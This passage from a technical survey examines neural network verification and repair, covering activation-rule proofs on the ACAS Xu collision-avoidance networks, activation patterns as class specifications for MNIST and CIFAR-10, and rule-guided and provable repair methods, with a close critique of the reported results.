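The proof of Property 1 follows the two-step scheme exactly. The solver took 5 minutes to prove that the strengthened rule implies an output of "clear of conflict" and 2 minutes to prove that every input in the region satisfies the rule. Each of the 48 neurons therefore stays in the same state across the region, which explains why such a narrow rule was enough. Even including the roughly 4.5 minutes it took to learn the rules for all the layers, the split proof took less than half as long as the direct one.

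The scheme could not work for Properties 2 and 3, because many known inputs in their regions did not satisfy the rule. No other single rule covered these regions completely either. Gopinath and colleagues therefore used a more complex split:

1. They took the known inputs in the region that satisfied the layer 5 rule and recorded which neurons were on or off up to that layer.
2. For each distinct pattern, they ran a separate check that every input in the region with this pattern gets clear of conflict. These checks ran in parallel and took an hour for Property 2 and 6 minutes for Property 3.
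3. For each pattern, they computed a box of inputs that lies entirely inside the pattern's region.
4. They divided the part of R outside all the boxes into pieces and checked these in parallel too.

Every box lies inside a pattern that step 2 has already checked, so steps 2 and 4 together cover the whole region. Some inputs lie inside a pattern but outside its box, and the solver checks these twice.

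The layer 5 rule no longer serves as an intermediate step in this proof, because it implies clear of conflict only in its strengthened form. Showing that inputs satisfy the learned version would not have been enough, so the solver had to check the advisory itself in every run. The rule only helped the researchers choose which patterns to start from. They had hoped to reuse a proved rule across properties, but this did not happen, even though all three properties share a postcondition and the same rule had the best coverage for each.

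### How large the savings were

The times for Properties 2 and 3 are not directly comparable with the time of a single direct run, because 2 hours 10 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes are the times of the longest jobs, not the totals for all jobs. On the researchers' eight-core server, for example, eight jobs of an hour and a half each would have used 12 hours of computing time, compared with 5 hours for the direct proof of Property 3.

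A fairer comparison would split the region into the same number of pieces without using neuron activations, then run Reluplex on those pieces in parallel. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the saving came from the activation patterns and how much from running many jobs at once. The smaller saving on Property 1 is better evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on parallel jobs.

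Property 2 can also be proved directly. In *Reluplex*, the solver proved the same property of the same network in 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours. The 2019 experiment had a time limit of 12 hours.

Results for one network may not carry over to the other 44. The 2017 paper includes a proof for the same region as Property 1, but for the network used when the previous advisory was strong left and 20 seconds remain until loss of vertical separation. That proof took about five and a half hours, while the 2019 proof for the network that Gopinath and colleagues chose took 31 minutes. Different computers may explain part of the gap.

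Solvers are now so much faster that these savings are mainly of historical interest. The annual verification competition has an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 problems. Four of the ten properties from the 2017 paper apply to all 45 networks, and six apply to one network each, including the property that became Property 2. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original proof times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds.

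One tool, nnenum, had already settled the whole set three years earlier. It proved 139 of the problems and found counterexamples for the other 47, while α,β-CROWN settled all but one, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the tools that succeeded on problems 92 to 109 took between about 1 and 28 seconds on each. The benchmark does not include properties 1 and 3 in exactly the form that Gopinath and colleagues used, so there are no directly comparable times for them.

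Relusplitter, another benchmark in the 2025 competition, makes harder problems from networks in several older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. It rewrites each network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Its stated motivation is that many established problems are now too easy or too hard to be useful for comparing modern solvers.

Splitting a proof at a learned rule might still help a modern solver on a larger network. The 2025 paper by Gopinath and colleagues recommends the method for deep networks in safety-critical uses, but its description of the method restates the 2019 idea and gives no new timings.

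### Explanations from the same rules

The researchers also used the rules to explain the network's advice. Here, an explanation is a condition on the inputs that a solver can prove is sufficient for a given advisory. Most other methods instead score how much each input contributed to one particular output.

They began with the inputs that satisfy the layer 5 rule and split the rule into many input properties by adding the on/off states of the earlier neurons. The solver proved 3,600 of these properties, taking an average of one minute each. The proven properties cover 5,532 known inputs, about 5% of those that support the layer 5 rule, which is an average of only about 1.5 inputs per property.

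Each input property is a list of linear inequalities in five variables, which is hard to read, so Gopinath and colleagues used a linear program to compute a box for each property, as they did for the mislabelled 1. The box has a lowest value loᵢ and a highest value hiᵢ for every input xᵢ, and the program maximises the sum of the widths hiᵢ − loᵢ. The whole box satisfies an inequality if its worst corner does. For W·X + b ≤ 0, the worst corner sets xᵢ to hiᵢ where its coefficient is positive and to loᵢ where it is negative.

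In the small network, for instance, the conditions x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 become lo₁ − hi₂ > 0 and hi₁ + hi₂ ≤ 0. The box with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −3 and −1 satisfies both, so the network predicts class 1 for every input in it.

For ACAS Xu, the boxes can be read as statements that an aviation expert can judge. In one, the intruder is 499 feet away, to the right or behind, and flying at no more than 150 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 100 to 571 feet per second. The advisory for this case is strong left, a hard turn away from the intruder. Gopinath and colleagues say that domain experts validated such properties and that some were new to the experts.

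The boxes are often very thin. Of the 20 listed in the paper that come from proved properties, 18 fix at least one input, usually the intruder's relative heading, to a single value at the precision given. The program never lets a box extend beyond the range of the known inputs that support its property, and this range can be a single point when there are only one or two. Real sensor readings would rarely match these values exactly. The researchers also computed boxes for some high-support patterns that the solver couldn't prove within 12 hours, and these boxes carry no guarantee.

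A minimal assignment explains the advice for one input. The method starts with the values of all five readings and drops them one at a time. Each time, a solver checks whether the remaining values still force the network to satisfy the rule. If they don't, the method restores the dropped value. The final list contains no unnecessary readings, although dropping them in a different order might have produced a shorter one.

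Gopinath and colleagues applied this to a clear-of-conflict rule at layer 2 with a support of 51,704. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the opposite direction, the distance and the two angles were enough to satisfy the rule, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts confirmed that this was a valid and previously unknown property of the network. It makes sense because two aircraft that far apart and flying away from each other are in no danger of colliding.

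This result holds only for those exact values of the distance and the angles, so it does not show that the network ignores speed for distant intruders in general. The solver's checks establish only that the three values imply the rule. To guarantee the clear-of-conflict advisory, the solver must separately prove that the rule implies it.

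## Activation patterns as specifications of a class

Engineers can write down much of what ACAS Xu should do because five readings describe an encounter and each has a physical meaning, but nobody can specify which combinations of 784 pixel values make a handwritten 1. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore usually use examples instead of a definition. They take an image with a known label and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly.

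In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argued that such proofs leave out almost all the images a classifier will receive. They proposed neural activation patterns (NAPs) as specifications instead, with one on/off pattern for each class. They published a peer-reviewed version under the same title at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

### Why proofs around known images cover so little

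The usual specification is a ball, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from a reference image x by more than a fixed radius ε:

> B(x, ε) = all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.05 lets each pixel change by up to 5% of the full range. In slides for their conference talk, Geng and colleagues say the field usually aims for better tools that verify bigger balls on bigger networks.

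They use an example from MNIST to argue that better tools cannot solve the problem. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image is 0.53 away, measured by the pixel that differs most. But an altered image that the network labels as an 8 is only 0.2 from the same training image. Any ball around the training image that reaches the test image also contains the altered one, so the proof must fail, however fast the solver is.

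For every MNIST digit, the smallest distance between two images of that digit is well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues report that balls around training images cover 0% of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a 2024 follow-up by Geng and three others, also reports 0% coverage, using a radius of 0.2.

This distance depends only on the pixel that changes most, so moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white and produce a distance close to 1. Balls therefore describe small tampering with an image, not the variety of people's handwriting. A proof about a ball shows that the network withstands such tampering, but it gives hardly any information about new images.

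### Building a pattern for a class

Two images of a 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still switch on much the same neurons. Geng and colleagues turn this observation into a simple counting procedure:

1. Run the network on every training image with a given label, and count how many of these images switch on each neuron.
2. Choose a number δ between 0.5 and 1.
3. If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, add the condition "on" to the pattern.
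4. If it is off for at least a share δ of the images, add the condition "off".
5. Leave all other neurons free.

The small network from the first section shows the effect of δ. The three class 1 inputs in its five-row table are (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). A and C are on and D is off for all three, but B is off for only two. With δ at 1, the pattern for class 1 is "A on, C on, D off", and all three inputs fit it. With δ at 0.6, agreement among two of the three inputs is enough, so the pattern gains the condition "B off" and (1, 0) no longer fits.

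Lowering δ thus makes a pattern stricter, which may seem backwards. δ sets how much agreement a neuron needs before it enters the pattern. A lower requirement admits more neurons, and each one adds a condition that an image has to meet. The counts for the MNIST test images show the same effect. The last two columns add up the counts for all ten digits:

| δ | Images of 0 that fit the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other images that fit the pattern for 0 | Images that fit their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Fits to another digit's pattern |
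|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

At a δ of 0.90, only 11% of the test images of the digit 0 fit the pattern, because δ applies to each neuron separately and an image must satisfy every condition. The paper's formal definition instead requires a share δ of the class to fit the whole pattern, and Geng and colleagues call their procedure an approximation.

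The 2024 paper counts 751 neurons in the pattern for 0 at a δ of 0.99, and 79% of the test images fit the whole pattern. If each neuron matched the pattern for exactly 99% of images, independently of the rest, only about 0.05% of images would fit. Many neurons must therefore match far more often than δ requires, or the mismatches must be concentrated in a few unusual images.

The decision trees in Prophecy select neurons that separate one label from the others, usually within a single layer. The counting procedure uses all hidden layers and doesn't compare classes, so a neuron that is on for every digit appears in all ten patterns. At a δ of 0.99, between 83% and 91% of the neurons in each digit's pattern also appear in the pattern of its most similar digit. Many conditions may therefore not help distinguish digits at all.

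### Three properties to prove

Geng and colleagues list three properties that a solver can check:

- **Non-ambiguity:** no input fits the patterns of two different classes.
- **NAP robustness:** for every input that fits the pattern of class i, the network gives class i a higher score than any other class.
- **NAP-augmented robustness:** the same holds for every input that fits the pattern and also lies within a ball around a given image.

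NAP robustness is an activation rule whose postcondition is "the predicted class is i". If a solver proves it for every class, non-ambiguity follows, because no input can have two highest scores. Non-ambiguity also follows directly when two patterns require opposite states of the same neuron. In the small network, the two inputs of class 2 give the pattern "B on, C off, D on". No input can fit both this pattern and the pattern for class 1, which requires C to be on.

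The experiments used the Marabou solver and networks from the 2021 verification competition. The MNIST networks have four or six layers of 256 neurons each. With δ at 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that fit any two digit patterns at once, so the patterns were ambiguous. With δ at 0.99, they proved that no two patterns overlap.

### What the solver proved about digits

For NAP robustness, the main result concerns the digit 1. Geng and colleagues started from the training image in their example and asked Marabou about each of the nine rival digits, with a limit of ten minutes:

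| Inputs in the query | Rivals ruled out | Counterexamples | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The same ball, with the pattern at δ = 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The same ball, with the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All images, with the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The proof in the last row covers the whole input space, whereas Prophecy's proofs hold only within boxes around training data. The proved pattern fits 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 84%, which applies only to the digit 1, although the abstract presents it as 84% of the data on MNIST. Across all digits, 78% of test images fit their own digit's pattern at this δ, but the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1.

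Geng and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally verified a significant share of unseen test images before. The proof establishes that the network gives the same answer throughout a large region that contains most images of a 1. It adds little for a single test image, because anyone can run the network and see which class it predicts. It also doesn't show that the image is safe from tampering, because an image can fit the pattern but lie so close to the edge of the region that a tiny change switches one neuron and takes the image outside the guarantee.

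To test NAP-augmented robustness, the researchers took seven MNIST problems from the competition for which solvers had already found a misclassified image inside the ball. After adding the patterns at a δ of 0.99, they proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at a radius of 0.3. For the remaining problem, an image of a 9, Marabou found a counterexample that the network labels as a 4. With the patterns at a δ of 1.00, they fully proved only one of the seven, even at a radius of 0.05.

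The network is no more robust in these cases. It still misclassifies the altered images that the competition's tools found, but the new specification excludes them because they don't fit the pattern.

### The tenfold bound on CIFAR-10

The second experiment used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Geng and colleagues again took seven competition problems with known counterexamples. Following the competition's design, each query covered only one wrong label, the next one in the list of ten classes, and Marabou had 30 minutes. No neuron had the same state for every training image of a class, so there was no pattern at a δ of 1.00. The table shows how many of the seven images passed:

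| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's claim of a bound ten times larger is based on the bottom right cell, where three of seven images passed at a radius of 0.12 instead of 0.012. That test used the strictest patterns and considered one of the nine wrong labels. Geng and colleagues don't report how many CIFAR-10 images fit these patterns. On MNIST, fewer than 8% of test images fit at a δ of 0.90, so the guarantee may apply to few real photographs within the larger balls.

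The result for a δ of 0.95 and a radius of 0.024 is too low. Marabou timed out on two images at that radius but succeeded on the same two at 0.12. A proof for the larger ball also covers the smaller one, so four images pass in that cell.

### Patterns with fewer conditions

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* describes three ways of finding shorter patterns that omit the conditions that contribute nothing. These patterns cover more unseen images, as long as the solver can still prove them.

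Coarsen is the most thorough. It drops one neuron at a time and restores it if the proof fails, as the 2019 search for input properties does. However, it starts from the pattern that the counting procedure produces for a whole class, while the 2019 search starts from the states recorded for a single input.

The result is minimal, but it may not have the fewest conditions possible. For example, if Coarsen starts from "A on, B off, C on, D off" in the small network and tries the neurons in alphabetical order, it ends with the single condition "C on", because C can be on only when D is off. If it tries C and D first, it ends with "A on, B off". The pattern "C on" covers a larger region, which includes the input (1, 0).

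StochCoarsen reduces the number of solver calls by randomly dropping many neurons at once. If a pattern needs s neurons and each neuron is kept with probability e^(−1/s), the chance of keeping all s is 1/e, or about 37%. When an attempt succeeds, the dropped neurons are removed permanently. The expected number of calls grows with s times the logarithm of the number of neurons. Since s is not known in advance, the program adjusts the probability after each attempt.

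OptAdvPrune uses the solver only at the end. It first generates adversarial examples with standard attacks and compares the neurons' on/off states for each image with the pattern. To exclude an adversarial image, the pattern must keep at least one neuron whose state differs for that image. If only one neuron differs, it is indispensable, and if several do, the program keeps them all.

These are the results for the digits 0, 1 and 4, in that order, on the four-layer MNIST network:

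| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Solver calls | Test images of the digit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting procedure, δ = 0.99 | 751, 745, 712 | 1, 1, 1 | 71.5%, 70.1%, 75.2% |
| Coarsen | 480, 491, 506 | 751, 745, 712 | 98.8%, 98.6%, 97.5% |
| StochCoarsen | 532, 559, 562 | 33, 27, 25 | 93.0%, 93.7%, 93.6% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618, 630, 699 | 15, 18, 21 | 81.3%, 85.5%, 84.1% |

Coarsen removes about a third of the neurons and raises coverage to nearly all test images of each digit. This takes hundreds of solver calls. With a limit of five minutes per call, the 751 calls for the digit 0 could take 63 hours. When a call times out, the program keeps the neuron, so some of these patterns may not be minimal. The starting coverage is also lower than in 2022 (70% instead of 84% for the digit 1), and the paper doesn't explain why. The appendix prints the same figures again for several other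 digits, so only the results for these three digits are usable.

The researchers also estimate that the volume of the regions grew by factors of up to a billion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and widening the permitted range of every pixel by less than 3% is enough to multiply the volume a billion times. So the share of real images covered is a more meaningful measure.

A smaller experiment on breast cancer diagnosis gave similar results. The network had four layers of 32 neurons and an accuracy of 95.6%. Coarsen cut the patterns for the two diagnoses from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and test coverage rose from about 81% to about 95%. OptAdvPrune kept 61 neurons for one diagnosis but missed 6 of the 31 that Coarsen found necessary. The paper describes OptAdvPrune's output as an upper bound on the essential neurons, but a limited set of attacks cannot guarantee this.

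For a head-on encounter, the researchers also drew the weak-left region of the ACAS Xu network that Gopinath and colleagues had studied. Removing conditions raised the proved share of the area from 21% to 54% in the version published in May 2025, but from 26% to 32% in the 2024 preprint, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Patterns in a larger network

The same paper applies the idea to VGG-19, a much larger image classifier trained on ImageNet. The patterns involve only its fully connected layers, which contain 8,192 neurons. No available solver could verify these patterns, so the researchers used OptAdvPrune to estimate smaller ones and did not verify the results. They limited the study to five classes, with about 1,000 training images and 350 test images each.

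On average, a pattern covered about 40% of the training images of its class. Test coverage varied, and for two classes it fell when the pattern had fewer neurons. For confectionery shops, it fell from 34% with 878 neurons to 23% with 845. Removing conditions from a pattern cannot lower its coverage, so either the patterns differ in some other way or the figures contain an error.

The researchers then selected images that the network classified correctly and that fit their class's pattern, and generated 100 adversarial examples from each. None of the altered images fit the pattern. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because OptAdvPrune had chosen neurons whose states changed under adversarial examples from the same two attack methods. The attacks were also designed only to fool the network. An attacker who knew the pattern could look for images that fool the network and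 still fit the pattern.

The researchers also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's answer. Leaving out every neuron outside the pattern hardly changed the maps. This suggests that the patterns retain much of the information the network uses, but it doesn't show that the network would correctly classify every image that fits a pattern.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

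A pattern taken from a trained network can be used to prove that the network treats a set of inputs consistently, but not that it has learned the right category. Suppose every training image of a 1 had a white dot in one corner and the network learned to detect the dot. The neurons that respond to the dot would be on for all those images, so they would be part of the pattern. A solver could then validly prove that the network labels every image that fits the pattern as a 1, even if some of those images showed an 8 with a dot. In a real case, the 2019 input property drawn from a mislabelled 1 guaranteed an error.

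The method uses human labels, because the counting procedure includes only images that people labelled as the digit in question. Labels can also be used to test the patterns. In the MNIST counts at a δ of 0.99, when an image fitted a pattern, it was the pattern for the image's own digit 99.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the patterns follow the digits, but it comes from held-out data, not the solver, and applies to images like those in the test set.

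The difficulty is greater with minimal patterns, because as conditions are removed, a pattern's region approaches the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class. The breast cancer percentages appear to come from a test set of 114 cases, of which the network classified 109 correctly and the two minimal patterns covered 108. A pattern that matched the network's decisions exactly would pass every proof, but it would define a 1 only as whatever the network classifies as a 1. The paper doesn't report how many images of other digits fit the minimal patterns. In the 2022 counts, loosening the patterns from a δ of 0.99 to 1.00 raised that number from 24 to 208.

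Geng and colleagues reply that the labels can be wrong. They show test images that fit the pattern of a digit other than their label, such as an image labelled 7 that the network classifies as a 9, and argue that the label looks less plausible than the network's answer. Without such images, they say, the patterns would meet their standard. They may well be right about individual images, since some handwriting is ambiguous. But they picked the examples themselves and don't report having independent people relabel them. If every disagreement were treated as a labelling error, no labelled image could show that a pattern is wrong.

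One of their examples also conflicts with their table. They show an image labelled 7 that they say fits the proved pattern for 1, but the table lists no such image at a δ of 0.99. It lists eight at 1.00, where the solver found counterexamples to the pattern.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* gives a more general defence of learned specifications. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot define precisely, but verification requires a precise definition. The researchers call this a chicken-and-egg problem and conclude that a separate algorithm has to learn the specification. On this view, a ball around a training image is also a learned specification, but it is badly overfitted because it hardly extends beyond that image.

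This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a complete definition of a handwritten 1, but a ball is still better justified as a specification than a pattern, because its standard comes from outside the network. A person labelled the image at the centre of the ball, and people can judge whether a small change leaves the digit the same. If the solver finds a misclassified image in a suitably small ball, the network has made a mistake.

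A counterexample to a pattern is harder to interpret because it may not look like a digit. In the 2023 version, Geng and colleagues treat such "garbage" images as a reason to refine the pattern, not as errors by the network. Somebody has to decide which images are garbage, so the judgement again comes from outside the network. Specifications written in human concepts are meant to build such an outside standard into the proof.

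## Repairing a network with activation rules as the target

A specification can reveal a network's errors, and repair aims to correct them by changing a small number of weights. Engineers could instead add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network, but this is slow, requires the original data and may change answers that were right.

The last layer is the easiest to repair. A failing input's label determines which score should be highest, and each score is a weighted sum of activations that the repair does not change. The requirement is therefore a linear inequality in the weight changes, which solvers handle well.

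Repairing a middle layer is harder because a label such as "2" specifies the network's correct output, but not the correct activations for that layer's neurons. A solver could work backwards from the label, but it would have to track how each weight change affects all the later layers, where neurons may switch on or off.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses activation rules to supply the missing target. If many images that a network correctly labels as a 2 share an on/off pattern at some layer, a 2 that it mislabels should probably have had that pattern too. The paper's tool, also called NNrepair, changes weights until the failing inputs match the pattern, so the solver can leave out the later layers. Three of the paper's five authors later wrote the 2025 description of Prophecy.

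### How NNrepair chooses what to change

NNrepair works on one layer and one class at a time:

1. It learns rules for correct classification with decision trees, as Prophecy does, and keeps the rule with the most support for the class.
2. It compares each failing input of that class with the rule. Any neuron in the wrong state is a suspect.
3. It scores every weight that leads into a suspect neuron. The score is the average size of the weight times the incoming activation over the failing inputs, minus the same average over inputs that the network gets right. A high score marks a weight that has more influence when the network is wrong.
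4. It adds an unknown change δ to each of the highest-scoring weights.
5. It asks a solver for values of δ that put the suspect neurons in the states that the rule requires. The solver must achieve this for a chosen set of inputs, which includes correctly classified ones so that the repair does not spoil them.

For an input X, the sum that a suspect neuron receives is

> Σᵢ (wᵢ + δᵢ)·Nᵢ(X) + Σⱼ wⱼ·Nⱼ(X) + b

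where i runs over the weights under repair and j over the rest. The earlier layers do not change, so the activations Nᵢ(X) and Nⱼ(X) are plain numbers, and each requirement is a linear inequality in the unknowns.

Solving for all the classes at once can be too difficult, so the method produces a separate repaired network, called an expert, for each class. The tool uses an expert's answer only when that expert assigns the image to its own class. If no expert does, the tool uses the original network's answer. If several do, it can use the original network's answer, take the most confident expert's answer or have the experts vote.

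Another option is to merge the experts into one network, which for a middle layer means averaging their weight changes. Merging does not slow the network down, whereas running all the experts from a middle layer made one MNIST network almost eight times slower. A filter can also discard experts that do worse than the original network on the training data.

### A repair worked through by hand

The paper's example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and no biases:

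- N₀ = ReLU(−x₀ + 2x₁)
- N₁ = ReLU(0.5x₀ + x₁)
- N₂ = ReLU(2N₀ − 1.5N₁)
- N₃ = ReLU(−0.5N₀ + 3N₁)
- y₀ = −1.5N₂ + 2N₃
- y₁ = 2.5N₂ + 1.5N₃

The network predicts class 0 if y₀ is larger than y₁ and class 1 otherwise. It correctly assigns (1, 1) and (1, 0) to class 0, and both inputs have N₂ off and N₃ on, so "N₂ off, N₃ on" is the rule for class 0.

The input (1.5, 2) should also be in class 0. It gives N₀ = 2.5 and N₁ = 2.75, so N₂ receives 2(2.5) − 1.5(2.75) = 0.875. N₂ is therefore on, which breaks the rule. N₃ is also on, with a value of 7, as the rule requires. Both scores come to 12.6875, and the tie puts the input in class 1.

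Two weights lead into N₂. For the weight from N₀, weight times activation is 5 on the failing input and averages 3 on the four inputs that the network gets right, so its score is the difference, 2. The weight from N₁ has a higher score, 4.125 − 1.3125 ≈ 2.81, so NNrepair changes that one. If it changes the weight by δ, N₂ receives 5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ) on the failing input, which is zero or less when δ is at most about −0.32.

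Usman and colleagues use δ = −0.4, which changes the weight from −1.5 to −1.9. N₂ then receives 5 − 5.225 = −0.225 and switches off. The scores become 14 and 10.5, so the network now predicts class 0. (The paper prints 13.3 instead of 14, which does not fit the weights.)

The rule can be proved for this network. When N₂ is off, the scores are 2N₃ and 1.5N₃, so class 0 scores higher whenever N₃ is on.

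However, satisfying the rule takes a bigger change than correcting the class. The two scores were tied, so even a tiny reduction in the weight would have fixed the classification, but NNrepair has to lower the weight until N₂ switches off. The paper's next example is the input (0.6, 1), which belongs to class 1 but which the repaired network puts in class 0. The paper does not mention that the first repair caused this error. With the old weight of −1.5, the scores for this input are 5.125 and 6.925, so the original network classified it correctly. A change of −0.33 would have satisfied the rule for (1.5, 2) and kept (0.6, 1) in class 1.

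Rule-guided repair cannot correct the new error because no neuron is in the wrong state. N₂ and N₃ are both on for (0.6, 1), as they are for (0, 1), which the network correctly puts in class 1. The researchers instead repair the last layer by raising the weight between N₃ and y₁ from 1.5 to 1.6. This lifts y₁ from 5.625 to 5.945, just above y₀ at 5.905.

### What the solver guarantees

If the solver finds a solution for a middle layer, the chosen inputs are certain to satisfy the rule in that class's expert. Whether they are also classified correctly depends on the rule, which is supported only by the many training images that agree with it. Usman and colleagues call correct classification "likely" and state that their method "does not provide any formal guarantees".

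Last-layer repair gives a stronger guarantee. The solver requires the correct class to have the highest score for every chosen input, so if it finds a solution, the expert classifies all of those inputs correctly.

Combining the experts can undo both results. An average of several weight changes may not satisfy any of the inequalities the solver satisfied for one class. In the last layer, the solver adjusts one score while treating the others as fixed, but the merged network changes several scores at once.

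Even if the guarantee held, it would cover few inputs. For last-layer repair, the researchers chose five failing and five correct images per class, plus up to 100 clean images in some experiments. It matters more whether the repair also helps on other images.

### Results by type of repair

Usman and colleagues tested NNrepair on three tasks: raising the ordinary accuracy of networks, repairing networks with a backdoor, and making networks more accurate on adversarial images, which they created with a standard attack. An attacker had planted the backdoor by adding a white square to some of the training images. The poisoned MNIST network labels images with the square as a 7, and the poisoned CIFAR-10 network labels them as a horse.

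Rule-guided repair was always applied to the dense layer just before the output, which had 100 to 512 neurons. The rules had an average support of 1,013 to 2,502 images per class, out of about 6,000, and marked 1 to 10 neurons as suspect. The solver found each expert within a minute, but setting up its constraints took 15 to 60 minutes.

The table gives the paper's summary of the results in percentage points, with the change on clean test images in brackets:

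| Task | Accuracy before | Rule-guided repair | Last-layer repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0 |
| MNIST, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| MNIST, poisoned images | 10.38% | +1.81 (−0.01) | +45.56 (−3.11) |
| MNIST, adversarial images | 28.37% | +3.87 (−4.15) | +10.40 (−3.14) |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned images | 15.89% | +0.81 (+0.02) | +3.77 (−0.61) |
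| CIFAR-10, adversarial images | 35.96% | +0.34 (−0.07) | +0.27 (−0.27) |

The gains of 45.56 and 10.40 points highlighted in the abstract both came from last-layer repair, which does not use an activation rule as its target. Rule-guided repair gained 1.81 and 3.87 points on the same tasks. On the adversarial MNIST task, rule-guided repair lost more accuracy on clean images than it gained on altered ones. Merging the experts did less harm, gaining about 2 points and losing 0.22.

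The summary understates one result that favours rules. In the detailed figures, one rule-guided repair gained 2.00 points on adversarial CIFAR-10 images and lost 0.45 on clean images. Last-layer repair gained at most 0.27 points on the adversarial images.

All these gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several ways of combining the experts and reported whichever did best on the test images. They advise users to make this choice on a separate validation set. The choice matters little for a gain of 45 points, but it matters more for the gains of 0.02 and 0.20 points, which amount to two and twenty images out of 10,000. A retraining tool called MODE changed the accuracy of the same two MNIST networks by +0.37 and −0.40 points.

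The success of the largest repair also depends on how the experts are combined. On MNIST images poisoned with the square, merging the experts or using the most confident one raised accuracy to between 49% and 56%, depending on how many clean images the solver had to preserve. Voting or falling back on the original network left accuracy at about 10%. Even the best version misclassified 44% of the poisoned images. An alternative is a monitor that rejects such images without changing any weights.

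The paper does not establish why rule-guided repair did so little against the backdoor. After the repair, images with the white square may match the pattern for their true digit but still get the label 7, because the pattern leaves many neurons unconstrained and some of these respond to the square. Alternatively, the repair may work on the chosen images but not on new ones. Counting how many test images match the pattern for their true digit after the repair, and how many of those get the right label, would distinguish the two explanations.

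### Using activation regions to guarantee a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use on/off patterns to make a repair provable. They explain that middle layers are hard to repair because each weight affects both the numbers a network computes and which neurons are on. In the small network above, lowering the weight into N₂ raises y₀ steadily for the input (1.5, 2) until the weight reaches about −1.82. N₂ then switches off, and y₀ stays at 14 however far the weight falls. A real network has a great many such kinks, at different weight values for different inputs.

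Their solution is to run two copies of the network side by side. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other copy computes the output, but each of its neurons passes on its value only if the matching neuron in the first copy is on. The repair changes only one layer of the second copy, so every input keeps its on/off pattern, and the output changes in proportion to the weight changes. Linear programming can then find the smallest change to that layer that gives all the chosen inputs the right output, or prove that no such change exists.

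The method can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. It cuts a line or a flat area of the input space into pieces on which every neuron keeps the same state. The network is linear on each piece, so repairing its output to meet a linear requirement at the corners repairs the whole piece. The pieces stay fixed during the repair because the first copy does not change.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on three networks:

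- **Image classification.** SqueezeNet, which has 727,626 parameters, classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images correctly in a version with nine classes, but only 18.6% of a set of unusually difficult photographs. The method corrected all 752 of these photographs in under nine minutes, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the new images, also corrected them all but cost 13 to 15 points.
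- **Foggy digits.** For an MNIST network, the researchers repaired 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it, so the guarantee covers every density of fog in between. Accuracy on 10,000 other foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, at a cost of 5.9 points on clean ones. Fine-tuning did better with one choice of settings, gaining 60 points and losing 3.2, but with another it lost 31 points on clean images.
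- **Aircraft advisories.** One ACAS Xu network violates a safety property, and the method repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 correct answers.

The repair of the ACAS Xu network does not prove that the network satisfies the safety property. The property covers a five-dimensional region, and the available technique for dividing a region into pieces worked in at most two dimensions for networks of this size.

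The repaired network is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Its output can jump at the border between two pieces because the second copy's neurons do not switch at zero. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) later addressed repairing whole regions while keeping the original architecture.

### A patch for a single activation region

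*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network. The method starts with the failing input and records the state of every neuron. The inputs that share this complete pattern form a convex region on which the network is linear, as with the input properties in the first section. The patch corrects the output throughout this region and has almost no effect elsewhere.

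Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

> y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

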